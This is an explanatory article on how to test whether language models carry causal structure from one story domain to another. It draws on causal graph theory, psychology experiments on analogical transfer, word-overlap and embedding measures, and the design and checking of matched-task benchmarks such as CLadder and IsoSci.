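# Testing whether language models transfer causal structure to new surface domains

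## What does it mean for two tasks to share a causal structure?

A test of causal transfer checks whether a language model handles a causal problem the same way when the problem appears in a different setting. An evaluator might describe an economy in which two things each lower retirement savings, ask how likely one of them is, and then ask the matching question about ozone and humidity. The two questions differ in topic and vocabulary but have the same pattern of causes and the same right answer. Psychologists wrote stories like these for experiments on people, and some recent work on language models uses them directly.

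These tests are needed because a correct answer to a causal question doesn't by itself show how the model reached it. A model that links smoking to cancer may have reasoned from the causes described in the question, or it may have repeated a claim that appeared thousands of times in its training text. Yu and Zhou (2026) note in *Caliper* that an ordinary benchmark can't distinguish the two, because each question's causal structure always appears with its everyday wording. Changing the story while keeping the causal structure fixed can distinguish them, but only if "the same causal structure" has an exact definition. The mathematics of causal models provides one.

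### Causal models and their graphs

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each variable that has causes inside the model. The rule gives the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero if it is not. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and zero otherwise. The knob setting has no rule because its causes lie outside the model.

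*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the standard formal definition of a causal model, which consists of outside variables, inside variables, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. All the chance in the model comes from that distribution, so once the outside variables have fixed values, the functions determine the inside variables.

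The graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable that appears in its rule. Three small graphs recur often.

| Graph | Arrows | Example | When A and C are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C | Gas knob, gas level, flame | Once B is known |
| Common cause | A ← B → C | Fever, chicken pox, spots | Once B is known |
| Common effect | A → B ← C | Blown fuses, lights out, power cut | Only while B is unknown |

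The chicken pox and fuse examples come from *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*. Fever is evidence of spots, but it adds no information if a doctor already knows that the patient has chicken pox. By contrast, a blown fuse is evidence about a power cut only once somebody notices that the lights are out.

### Observing, intervening, imagining otherwise

We can ask different kinds of questions about the same causal model. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels.

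- Observing: if a customer buys toothpaste, how likely is the same customer to buy floss?
- Intervening: what happens if the shop doubles its price?
- Imagining otherwise: what would Joe earn now had he finished college, given that he left after two years and given his actual salary?

Information from a lower level is not enough to answer a question at a higher level. For example, sales records alone cannot show the effect of doubling the price, because customers may respond in ways that do not appear in the records.

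In a structural causal model, intervening on a variable means discarding the rule that determines it and setting its value directly, which removes every arrow pointing into it on the graph. Park and Lee give an example of a clinic where intervening reverses which of two treatments looks better. Physicians there give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, and recovery depends on both age and treatment. When the example's one free parameter is 0.1, none of the patients on treatment 0 recover, compared with 37.5% of those on treatment 1. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks worse in the clinic's records because the patients who received it were too old to recover on either treatment.

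Questions about what would have happened otherwise require one more step. The reasoner first uses what actually happened to update its beliefs about the outside variables, then changes the rule and recalculates.

The levels matter for test design because two different graphs can give the same answer to every observation question. Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, taught people a chain and a common cause using the same 32 example cases for both. In those cases, X1, one of the outer variables, is present 75% of the time when Y, the middle variable, is present. If Y is the common cause, forcing it to be present leaves X1 at 75%. If the graph is a chain running from X1 through Y, forcing Y cuts the arrow from X1 to Y, so X1 returns to its base rate of 50%. A test made only of observation questions therefore cannot tell whether a model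 has understood a chain or a common cause.

Pearl's barrier applies to a learner that has only observations. A cover story that states that low interest rates cause low savings gives a language model causal information, so in principle the model has what it needs to answer questions at the higher levels too.

### Separating the structure from the names

The definition of a causal model does not depend on what its variables are called. Yu and Zhou represent a causal question as a causal model, a query about it, the correct answer, and a separate map that assigns each variable an English name. In their smoking story, the map names the first variable "smoking", another "tar deposit" and another "cancer". If the map instead names the variables X1, X2 and X3, the graph, the probabilities, the query and the correct answer stay the same.

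A matched pair presents the same causal model and query under two different maps from variables to names. Reversing the model's arrows while keeping the names produces the opposite, a foil. Each map must be one-to-one, because a story that used the same name for two variables would not preserve the causal structure.

The map has to cover values as well as variables. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave models a sociology story in which high urbanization caused high social mobility in some versions and low mobility in others. Both versions have the same causal arrow, but they differ in which state of mobility counts as "present".

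Real cover stories also differ in more than their labels. In the same materials, each causal link comes with a sentence of explanation, such as that big cities offer chances to get ahead, and this sentence has to change along with the names. It may also suggest how strong the link is, which does no harm when the task states the strengths as numbers. When the task omits them, readers may estimate different strengths for two stories with the same graph, so the evaluator can claim only that the arrows match.

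### One structure told twice

A small case with all the numbers filled in shows what a full match looks like. Two causes, C1 and C2, are independent, and each is present with probability 0.5. They produce an effect E by a rule called noisy-OR, in which C1 and C2 stand for 1 when present and 0 when absent:

P(E=1) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, fit this same formula to language models' answers. Each cause, when present, can independently produce the effect, with probability m1 for the first and m2 for the second. Unmentioned background factors can also produce it, with probability b. The effect is absent only if all of these fail, so the formula multiplies their probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1. For example, if b = 0.1 and m1 = m2 = 0.8, the probability of the effect when both causes are present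 is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.964.

| C1 | C2 | Chance of the effect | Chance of this row and the effect together |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| present | absent | 0.820 | 0.205 |
| absent | present | 0.820 | 0.205 |
| present | present | 0.964 | 0.241 |

In the economy story, which uses variables from Kolvoort and colleagues, low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low retirement savings. An analyst sees that savings are low and wants to know how likely it is that interest rates are low. If trade deficits are normal, only the two rows with C2 absent remain, and the probability is 0.205 / (0.205 + 0.025), or about 0.89. If trade deficits are high, it is 0.241 / (0.241 + 0.205), or about 0.54. An analyst who doesn't know the level of trade deficits should estimate 0.66.

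This drop from 0.89 to 0.54 is explaining away. Low savings need a cause, and once high trade deficits can account for them there is less reason to suspect interest rates as well. Before anyone looks at savings, the deficits have no bearing on interest rates, which stay at 0.5 either way. (People explain away too, though usually less than the arithmetic demands.)

The weather story takes its variables from *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025). High ozone and low air pressure each cause low humidity. A forecaster observes low humidity and asks whether ozone is high. Using the same table as before, the probability of high ozone is 0.205 / (0.205 + 0.025), or about 0.89, when air pressure is normal, and 0.241 / (0.241 + 0.205), or about 0.54, when it is low. A reader who associates low pressure with damp weather may find this story implausible, but that knowledge should not affect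 the calculation.

The two tasks also match on questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Suppose a law forces savings down regardless of the economy. Low savings are then no evidence about interest rates, and the probability that rates are low returns to 0.5. Similarly, if a machine dries the air, low humidity is no evidence about ozone. Suppose instead that rates were low, deficits were normal and savings were low. Savings would have been low even with normal rates only if the background factors were at work, and the probability of that, given what happened, is 0.1 / 0.82, or about 0.12. The parallel question about humidity has the same answer.

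Two tasks with identical causal graphs can have different right answers if their rules combine the causes differently. The gas grill also contains a common effect, since gas level and igniter both have arrows into the flame, but the flame requires both causes. Anyone who sees a flame already knows that the gas is flowing and that someone pressed the igniter, so learning one of these facts doesn't change the probability of the other, and no explaining away occurs. A test that treats tasks as equivalent because their graphs match can therefore mark a good reasoner wrong.

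### Structure-mapping theory

Structure-mapping theory, a psychological account of analogy that Dedre Gentner published in 1983, distinguishes attributes of single objects, such as the Sun being hot, from relations between objects, such as the planets revolving around the Sun. There are also relations between relations, as when the Sun being more massive than the planets causes them to revolve around it. An analogy between the solar system and an atom carries over the relations but not the attributes, so it doesn't imply that the nucleus is hot.

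The theory adds that people prefer to carry over relations that form a connected system. Causal claims tend to belong to such systems because "causes" links one statement to another. In the two stories above, interest rates correspond to ozone, trade deficits to air pressure and savings to humidity, only because of their positions in the graph. Since the two causes are equally strong, pairing interest rates with air pressure would work just as well. If m1 were larger than m2, only one pairing would preserve the causal strengths.

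Gentner's theory also describes a process in which a person lines up the two systems, projects an inference from the familiar one to the new one, and checks whether it holds there. A matched pair guarantees that such a projection would succeed, but not that a person or model performs it.

### Three claims a test might support

At a minimum, a test can show that a model answers both versions correctly. This requires known right answers, which some of the best-known materials lack. Dettki and colleagues (2026), for example, gave more than 20 models a common-effect graph in stories about the economy, weather and sociology, without stating any probabilities. The spread of answers did not differ significantly between the three topics for any model. This is some evidence that the models treat the topics alike, but it is coarse, because a model could give the same mixture of high and low numbers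 in each story while attaching them to different questions.

A stronger claim is that the model uses one version of the task to solve the other. The results just described cannot test this, because each prompt contained only one story and one question, which left the model nothing to transfer from. A test would need to compare performance on the weather task with and without the economy task beforehand. Because matched versions have the same answer, a model that has seen 0.54 worked out for interest rates can get the ozone question right by copying 0.54. Asking the second story's question with the other cause absent changes the answer to 0.89, so copying fails but the method is just as useful. A model that already solves the weather task unaided has nothing to gain from the economy task, however well it recognizes the similarity.

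The most ambitious claim is that the model uses a single representation for both stories. Correct answers do not establish this, because two separate routines, one for economics and one for weather, would also produce them. Wrong answers do not refute it, because a model could recognize the common effect in both stories but always ignore the second cause, and so answer 0.66 in both. A model that gives 0.66 for anything resembling a probability question would make the same errors. To distinguish these possibilities, an evaluator needs more than the answers to a single pair of stories. For instance, the evaluator could train the model on one story and check what changes in the other, or examine the model's internal activity while it reads them.

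## Why does shared wording make a transfer result ambiguous?

If a model does better on the ozone question after reading the interest-rate story, it may have carried over the causal structure, or it may have reused the answer because both questions end with the same sentence. If the model does no better, it may have failed to identify the structure, or it may have identified it in both stories without connecting them. In the 1980s, psychologists faced the same uncertainty about people, and their experiments separated some of these explanations.

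### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students to solve a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. A strong ray would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in its path, and a weak ray would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once, so that they add up only there.

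Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so the general sends small groups down many roads and they arrive together. The two texts have little vocabulary in common, but the obstacle and the way around it correspond. (The match is imperfect, since the mines threaten the army itself while the rays threaten the tissue around the tumor.)

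Of the students who had the story in front of them and were told to use it, 76% proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8% of students without a story. In a later experiment, 27 students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant stories in what looked like a memory test, then tried the medical puzzle. Twelve were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them (92%) solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, three (20%) solved it, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled about three quarters of the fortress story, so forgetting doesn't explain the gap.

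These groups are small, but Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. Gick and Holyoak also found a smaller effect when students memorized only the fortress story. Of those students, 43% solved the puzzle before the hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

The hint told students that something they had read was relevant, but not how the general's plan applied to rays. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing hinted and unhinted groups as a way to study retrieval, the step in which a person finds a useful source in memory. A student has to find the story and then apply it, and the hint mostly removes the first step.

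In 1983 the same two researchers gave some students a second story, in which firefighters put out a fire by spraying it from several directions. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) reports that students who compared the two stories solved the radiation problem more often, both before and after the hint, than students who read one of them alongside an unrelated story. According to the study's abstract on CAUSEweb, transfer depended heavily on how well students had described what the stories had in common. A student with a good general description may no longer need to recall either story, so success after reading several stories is weaker evidence that the student drew an analogy with any one of them.

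### Changing surface and structure separately

The fortress story and the tumor problem differ in so many ways that the 1980 experiments can't show which differences made it hard for people to think of the story. Holyoak and Koh therefore wrote four versions of a story much closer to the radiation problem. In the original, the filament of a sealed lightbulb has snapped. A strong laser could fuse it but would break the glass, so the repairers aim several weak lasers at it from different directions.

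The researchers changed the surface by replacing the lasers with ultrasound, which is less like X-rays. They changed the structure by removing the danger to the glass and writing that no available machine was strong enough alone. Combining weak beams still works in that version, but bringing them in from different directions no longer protects anything.

| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved the radiation problem before a hint | Solved it before or after the hint |
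|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Averaged over the two structures, switching from lasers to ultrasound cut unprompted solutions from 51% to 26%. After the hint, the switch made almost no difference (68% against 64%). Weakening the structural match lowered the solution rate at both stages, including by 24 percentage points after the hint. So the unfamiliar surface mainly kept students from thinking of the story, while the altered structure also made the story less useful to those who had thought of it.

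Each version had only 15 or 16 readers, and the surface change was a single swap of equipment. Holyoak and Koh warned that several surface changes at once might make a source harder to apply as well as to find. They cited an earlier experiment in which a seemingly minor surface change hindered six-year-olds even when the experimenters told them to use the story.

### What people remember and what they judge sound

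*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) removed problem-solving from the task. Participants read 32 stories. About a week later, they read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind.

In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at Karla, a hawk, and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. One new story kept this plot but was about two countries. A badly aimed missile attack fails, the target country sells the attacker the computers that the attacker lacked, and the attacker promises peace. Another new story kept a bird and an archer but changed the plot. An eagle gives away her feathers in return for a promise of safety, and the archer later kills her with an arrow fitted with them.

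In the second experiment, new stories with similar characters and events but a different plot reminded people of the original 53% of the time. Stories that shared the events and plot but had different characters did so 12% of the time. Other participants rated how well a reader could predict one story from the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the stories with the same plot higher (4.16) than those with similar characters (2.70). People recognized a sound analogy when they saw both stories, but they seldom recalled the analogous story on their own.

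Gentner and colleagues also avoided repeating words. They changed the hawk to an eagle and the hunter to a sportsman, so the reminders came from similar meanings, which a simple count of shared words would not have detected.

Psychologists still disagree about how strongly surface similarity affects which stories people recall. *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020) reports three experiments in which structure influenced story recall more than surface similarity did. *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* found that people recalled surface matches more often than distant analogies when the matches shared both objects and events with the new story, but not when they shared only objects. The disagreement is about how often people recall a distant analogy, so it doesn't affect the evidence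 that recalling one and applying it are separate steps.

### Finding and applying in a language model

For a language model, the difficulty of finding a source depends on where the evaluator put it. If the economy story comes just before the weather question in the prompt, the model only has to treat it as relevant. If the economy story was instead in the training data, the only cue to it in the prompt is whatever the two stories have in common. A poor result could then mean that the model never drew on the source, even though it could have applied it.

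An instruction such as "use the method from the earlier example" serves the same purpose as Gick and Holyoak's hint. In their memory experiment, students rarely transferred a solution between domains without the hint but nearly always did with it, so running only one condition would have given a misleading picture of how often students transfer solutions.

Shared wording can accidentally hint that two stories are related. A model that connects them because both mention thermostats may still have to work out the answer from the causal structure, which is a real but limited form of transfer. Shared wording is a more serious problem when it supplies the answer itself.

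### How a model can be right without the structure

One way a model can answer correctly without transferring the causal structure is to copy from words that the source and target share. Suppose a worked example describes a bakery where either a faulty thermostat or a stuck timer can burn the bread. The bread is burnt and the timer turns out to be stuck, so a faulty thermostat becomes less likely. The target question is about a pottery where either fault can crack the pots. A model that has linked "stuck timer" to "less likely" gets this right. It would give the same answer if the pots cracked only when both faults occurred together, but that answer would be wrong because, as with the gas grill, there would be no explaining away.

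A model doesn't even need the source story when the cause and effect are a familiar pair, such as smoking and cancer. When asked whether cancer rates would fall if people stopped smoking, it can answer yes without reading any story. Suppose that in the target story, a gene makes people smoke and separately gives them cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The correct answer in that story is no, but a model that relies on the familiar pairing would still answer yes.

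The target can also be a famous problem. An evaluator might write a new story about gardeners who put out a compost fire with several thin hoses, then ask about the tumor and the rays. The radiation problem has been in psychology textbooks for more than forty years, so a model may have memorized the solution and answer correctly without using the gardener story. Gick and Holyoak asked participants whether they had already known the solution and discarded the data of those who had, but a model's answer about what was in its training text is much less reliable.

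Templates are harder to notice because the stories they produce look unrelated. A test might contain 200 stories about farms, hospitals and airports, each with two possible causes of an effect. Each story ends with a statement that one cause occurred and a question about whether the other is now more or less likely. If either cause is always enough to produce the effect, the answer is always "less likely". A model could learn to give that answer from a few examples and score perfectly on new topics without working out what causes what.

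### How a new surface can hide what a model understands

Changing the wording to prevent these shortcuts can make the test harder for reasons unrelated to causal structure. For example, the statement that either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn might become "Either an undershoot in the brine index or a non-negative sluice tilt suffices to bring about sub-threshold clarity." The graph still has two causes and one effect, but the reader now has to remember unfamiliar terms and work out which state of each variable counts as present. A model could get all the arrows right and still treat "sub-threshold clarity" as the absence of the effect.

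Length can have a similar effect. If the new story needs three paragraphs of background where the old one needed a sentence, the model has to pick the causal information out of more irrelevant detail. A story that contradicts common knowledge is also harder, because the model must follow the stated rules while its training favors others.

People lose accuracy on reworded stories too. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) cites a story-analogy test in which paraphrasing the correct answer lowered GPT-4's score from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. The model's larger drop suggests that it relied more on wording than people did. But people's scores also fell, which is a reason not to attribute all of GPT-4's 14-point drop to a failure to grasp structure.

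### Measuring the overlap

Evaluators can try to limit shared wording by measuring it, most simply by counting words. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) combines three such measures to check how far a paraphrase departs from its original. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The other two measures are the share of the original's three-word sequences that recur in the paraphrase and the same share for its five-character sequences.

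The table compares each of several invented sentences with "Because the valve was stuck, the tank overflowed" to show what the word-based measures detect.

| Sentence | What changed | Jaccard similarity | Three-word sequences in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because the tank overflowed, the valve was stuck. | Direction of cause | 1.00 | 50% |
| Because the gate was open, the sheep escaped. | Topic, with the same phrasing | 0.27 | 0% |
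| A jammed tap made the cistern spill over. | Wording, with the same event | 0.07 | 0% |

The sentence that reverses cause and effect has a perfect Jaccard score, so high overlap can't show whether two tasks have the same structure. The sentence about sheep copies the original's phrasing exactly, but a new word interrupts every three-word sequence, so the measured overlap is zero. A test built from a single template could therefore pass this check. If the evaluator replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with blanks, leaving "was" in place, the sheep sentence and the original become identical and the template is obvious.

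Survey designers have a similar problem when questionnaire items repeat stock phrases. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) recalculates the similarity between items after deleting every word that appears in at least half of them, and runs a separate check with paraphrased items. If the similarity disappears when those words are deleted, it came from the shared template.

Embeddings can detect similarities that word counts miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, and two texts count as similar when their lists point in nearly the same direction. Embeddings can place "jammed tap" close to "stuck valve", and an eagle close to a hawk. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026), a paper on exam questions, notes that embeddings capture related themes but give no explicit measure of sentence complexity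 or question format. Two stories with the same layout but different topics can therefore have dissimilar embeddings.

It is also unclear how much structure an embedding contains. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) tested whether embeddings group short statements about a heat engine by physical correctness or by phrasing, and phrasing had the stronger influence. Inani and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with 18 story problems, each offering a true analogy and a false one that shared its characters and events but not its causal structure. Embeddings from BERT, an older language model, placed the source story closer to the true analogy in 14 of the 18, where guessing would average nine, but the two similarity scores were usually close. In the example they print, the events also occur in the same order as in the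 source in the true analogy but not in the false one, so narrative order could account for some of the successes.

Embedding similarity therefore does not measure surface similarity alone, and correcting a transfer score for it might remove some of the structural effect that the test was meant to detect. Results from one test also may not apply to another. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) used embeddings to search for mathematics problems that call for the same technique. When the wording was heavily disguised, the right problem never ranked first, though it appeared further down the list. A simple word-overlap check gave opposite results on the study's two benchmarks, depending on how their builders had varied the surface.

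Checking whether a target is already well known requires a different comparison, between the test and a large body of text like the model's training data. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) counted the 13-word sequences that its problems shared with a collection of scientific papers. The most heavily flagged problem in its test set had 49 matches, but they came from a standard way of defining a matrix in that field, so they are not evidence that anyone had published the problem itself. Conversely, a reworded version of the radiation problem could have no matches and still be familiar.

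Overlap measures are most informative when the condition with more overlap performs worse. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) trained five models on problems that shared either the target's topic or its method of solution. The same-topic problems were worded more like the targets. They shared more distinctive words with them, and their average embedding similarity to the nearest match was 0.739, compared with 0.705 for the same-method problems. Yet training on the same-method problems helped more. Similarity between the problem statements can't explain that advantage, although these measures would miss any phrasing that recurred only in the worked solutions.

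## How are matched tasks written, and how is the match checked?

Evaluators have to give both tasks the same causal structure when writing them, then check that the finished tasks still share it, because overlap measures can show only that the tasks look different. Some evaluators generate stories from a formal causal model, some write them by hand, and some give a language model one task and ask it to write a matching one.

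### Generating stories from a causal model

CLadder, a benchmark released in 2023, starts from the mathematics and adds the words last. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes how its generator builds a question:

1. It picks one of ten small graphs with three or four yes-or-no variables. One variable is marked as the treatment and another as the outcome.
2. It picks a type of question that the graph can answer, such as whether the treatment raises the chance of the outcome. The ten types cover all three of Pearl's levels.
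3. It sets the probabilities and computes the right answer from them.
4. It picks a story, which is essentially a list of names for the variables, and puts the names and probabilities into sentence templates.

In the third step, the generator also works out which probabilities the formula needs and includes them in the prompt. Suppose the size of a kidney stone affects both who gets a treatment and who recovers. To find the treatment's effect, a reader must compare treated and untreated patients separately for each size, then average the two differences, weighted by the share of patients with each size. Say 60% of patients have small stones, and treatment raises their recovery rate from 60% to 70%. For large stones, it raises the rate from 30% to 50%. The effect is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, so the answer to "does the treatment help?" is yes.

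Jin made three versions of the stories by changing the names. The table uses a textbook example about university admissions, in which the first variable affects the other two and the second affects the third.

| Version | Recipe | The three variables |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Take the names from textbooks and papers on causal inference | Gender, department competitiveness, admission |
| Anti-commonsense | Replace either the outcome with an unlikely one or the treatment with an irrelevant one, at random | Gender, department competitiveness, peanut allergy |
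| Invented words | Replace every name with a made-up word of up to five letters from a list written by GPT-4 | Ziblo, truq, fyze |

The anti-commonsense version keeps all the causal arrows, so it is a match for the original, not a foil. It also keeps most of the names, while the invented-word version changes all of them and so differs much more from the original.

A generator like this can produce exact matched pairs by putting one set of probabilities into two stories. Jin describes a looser match for the main dataset of 10,112 questions. Each combination of story, graph and question type has roughly the same number of questions in each version, and half of all the answers are yes. This makes the versions comparable as groups, but a commonsense question may not have an invented-word twin with the same numbers. An evaluator would have to generate that twin to test whether new names changed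 the answer to a particular question.

Jin also checked the language. A grammar checker found 1.26 errors per 100 words, and a graduate student judged 96% of 50 sampled questions understandable. An expert answered 82% of 50 questions correctly. These figures describe the dataset as a whole. To compare versions, an evaluator would need separate figures for each, since a sentence about people who are "truq" may be much harder to follow than one about people who were admitted.

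Templates guarantee that the two stories give the same information in the same order. They also repeat any accidental clue in both stories, and *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found many such clues in CLadder's templates.

Another design uses puzzles without a story. *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, by Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, uses CausalARC, a set of grid puzzles whose causal models people wrote as Python programs. Running a program on random inputs produces pairs of grids, before and after, and the same program can produce the results of interventions and counterfactuals. Puzzles from one program share a causal model exactly, and the program computes every answer. CausalARC tests whether a language model can work out a causal rule from examples. Because the puzzles have no topic to change, it doesn't test whether the model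 can transfer the rule from one topic to another, such as from economics to weather.

### Writing the stories by hand

Dettki and colleagues gave language models stories about the economy, weather and sociology from *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, Rehder and Waldmann's 2017 study of human reasoning. Each prompt introduces the domain, describes the two values of each variable, states and explains each causal link, lists what the reader has observed, and asks for a probability. The same 11 questions follow every story.

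Each prompt includes a sentence stating that either cause can produce the effect on its own. This rules out a reading in which the effect needs both causes, as the flame on the gas grill does.

A person who writes each story can make it read naturally and choose explanations of similar strength. People can then try the stories before any language model does, as 48 students did with these. The drawback is that there are few stories, so if one explanation makes a link sound unusually strong, it affects a third of the data. Published stories also become less reliable as tests, because later language models may have been trained on them.

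Readers can assume causal links that a story doesn't state, even when the story is written by hand. In the economy story, low interest rates and high trade deficits are meant to be independent causes of low savings. A reader who knows that interest rates affect exchange rates, and through them trade, may assume a link between the two. The same reader may not assume a link between ozone and air pressure, the corresponding causes in the other story. The two stories would then state the same causal structure, but the reader would interpret them as having different ones.

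### Asking a language model for the partner

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) contains 144 pairs of science problems, with the second problem in every pair written by a language model. The researchers used the pairs to test whether a model's reasoning mode improves its reasoning or mainly helps it recall facts. They define "structure" as the steps of a solution. Only one of their five problem types, a chain in which A leads to B and B leads to C, is about causes. The others are recalling a formula and substituting values, converting units, applying a conservation law, and reasoning with proportions. The method would also work for causal stories, and the paper gives enough detail to see where it can go wrong.

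Two problems count as a matched pair if they meet four conditions:

- They come from different sciences.
- They belong to the same problem type.
- The facts needed for one correspond one-to-one to the facts needed for the other, and swapping them turns one solution into the other.
- No fact is needed for both.

Abdaljalil and colleagues began with 2,411 problems. Most came from existing benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 96 on earth science. Removing near-duplicates (Jaccard similarity above 0.40) left 2,190. For each of the six pairings of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, they sampled up to 25 problems and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write three partners for each. This gave 429 candidate pairs.

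Three language models then judged every candidate pair: Claude Sonnet 4.5 again, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Each gave four scores from 1 to 5, for whether the two problems used the same reasoning, needed separate knowledge, were equally difficult, and contained all the necessary information. The stated rule accepts a pair only if the lowest of the 12 scores is at least 3.5. Since the judges gave whole numbers, every score had to be 4 or 5. Under this rule 217 pairs passed, and the researchers kept 144 so that each pairing of sciences had between 22 and 25.

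Two experts with PhD-level training checked a sample of 50 candidate pairs, half accepted by the judges and half rejected. The experts agreed with each other on 42. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that, among those 42, the experts endorsed 94% of the pairs the judges had accepted. The judges had accepted one bad pair and rejected three good ones.

The 94% looks less reassuring once the eight pairs that divided the experts are counted. The published figures imply that the 42 pairs they agreed on were 17 that the judges had accepted and all 25 that the judges had rejected, so the judges had accepted all eight disputed pairs. Both experts therefore endorsed 16 of the 25 accepted pairs in the sample, or 64%. They both rejected one and split over the other eight. Nobody knows how many of those eight are good matches, but leaving them out removes the cases in which the match was hardest to judge.

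### How fine-grained does "the same structure" have to be?

Abdaljalil and colleagues illustrate a matched pair with a question about a gas and one about an acid. In the first, the solver has to find the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas that fill 49.2 liters at 300 K. In the second, the solver has to find the pH of an acid with a concentration of 0.10 and a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

- Gas: P = nRT / V = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atmosphere
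- Acid: pH = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.10) ≈ 2.87

Both solutions fit the description "recall a formula, substitute the values, compute", but the gas question requires multiplication and division, while the acid question requires a square root and a logarithm. The facts to recall don't correspond one-to-one either, because the solver has to remember the gas constant, 0.0821, as well as the gas law, whereas the acid question supplies its constant.

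If a language model answers the gas question correctly and the acid question incorrectly, Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge. The model might instead know the formula and make a mistake with the logarithm. Even the grading treats the two questions differently. Numerical answers in IsoSci can be off by up to 2%. A 10% error in the pressure fails, but a 10% error in the acid's hydrogen ion concentration changes the pH by only about 1.4%, so it passes. (The paper acknowledges that the 2% rule may not suit logarithmic quantities.)

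Another printed pair is a closer match but has a similar problem. In the first task, liquid moves at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm wide, and the solver has to find its speed where the pipe is 3 cm wide. The area depends on the square of the width, so the answer is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. In the second task, gas passes through a membrane at a rate of 0.12 per square centimeter where the area is 4 cm², and the solver has to find the rate where it is 6 cm². The question gives the areas directly, so the solver doesn't need to square anything, and the answer is 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08.

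A solver who forgets to square the ratio in the pipe question gets 12 m/s, which is one of the four options. The membrane question has no equivalent option. Its options include 0.18, the result of inverting the ratio, but the pipe question has no option for that mistake. A model that knows the physics and the chemistry equally well could therefore pass one question and fail the other.

Wrong options are easy to overlook when copying a question's structure. In *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, Wu and Ismaili (2026) had a chain of OpenAI model agents rewrite 13 multiple-choice questions, which produced 247 new ones over 19 successful runs. They rated the new questions themselves and found that 95% kept the physics of the original, but only 59% kept the logic behind its wrong options. In one original, two wrong options were the horizontal and vertical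 components of a distance. The new version offered 8 as an option when the distance was about 8.06, and marked "none of the above" as correct. Whether these questions match the originals depends largely on which features the evaluator checks.

Physics teachers haven't agreed on a definition either. Wu and Ismaili trace a strict one to Simon and Hayes, who required every successive stage of one problem to correspond to a stage of the other. That definition is hard to apply when people can solve a problem in several ways. More recent researchers tend to require only that two problems use the same core principles, as the pipe and membrane problems do.

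How closely tasks must match depends on the conclusion the evaluator wants to draw. To find out only whether formula problems are harder in chemistry than in physics, it may be enough to compare a large sample of problems that share a label. To conclude that a model lacked a fact, the evaluator has to match everything else that could have caused the mistake, including the arithmetic, the answer options and the grading.

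Matching causal tasks by graph alone is too coarse for most purposes, because two questions about the same graph can differ in whether they require an adjustment. In the admissions example, gender affects competitiveness and both affect admission. To find the effect of competitiveness on admission, a solver has to adjust for gender because it influences both. To find the total effect of gender on admission, the solver only has to compare the admission rates of men and women. CLadder treats these as different cases because the treatment variable differs.

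The match also depends on the numbers. Suppose the question in two paired stories is whether a cause raises the chance of an effect. In one story the chance rises from 20% to 70%, and in the other it rises from 43% to 45%. The correct answer is yes in both, but a small arithmetic error could reverse the answer only in the second.

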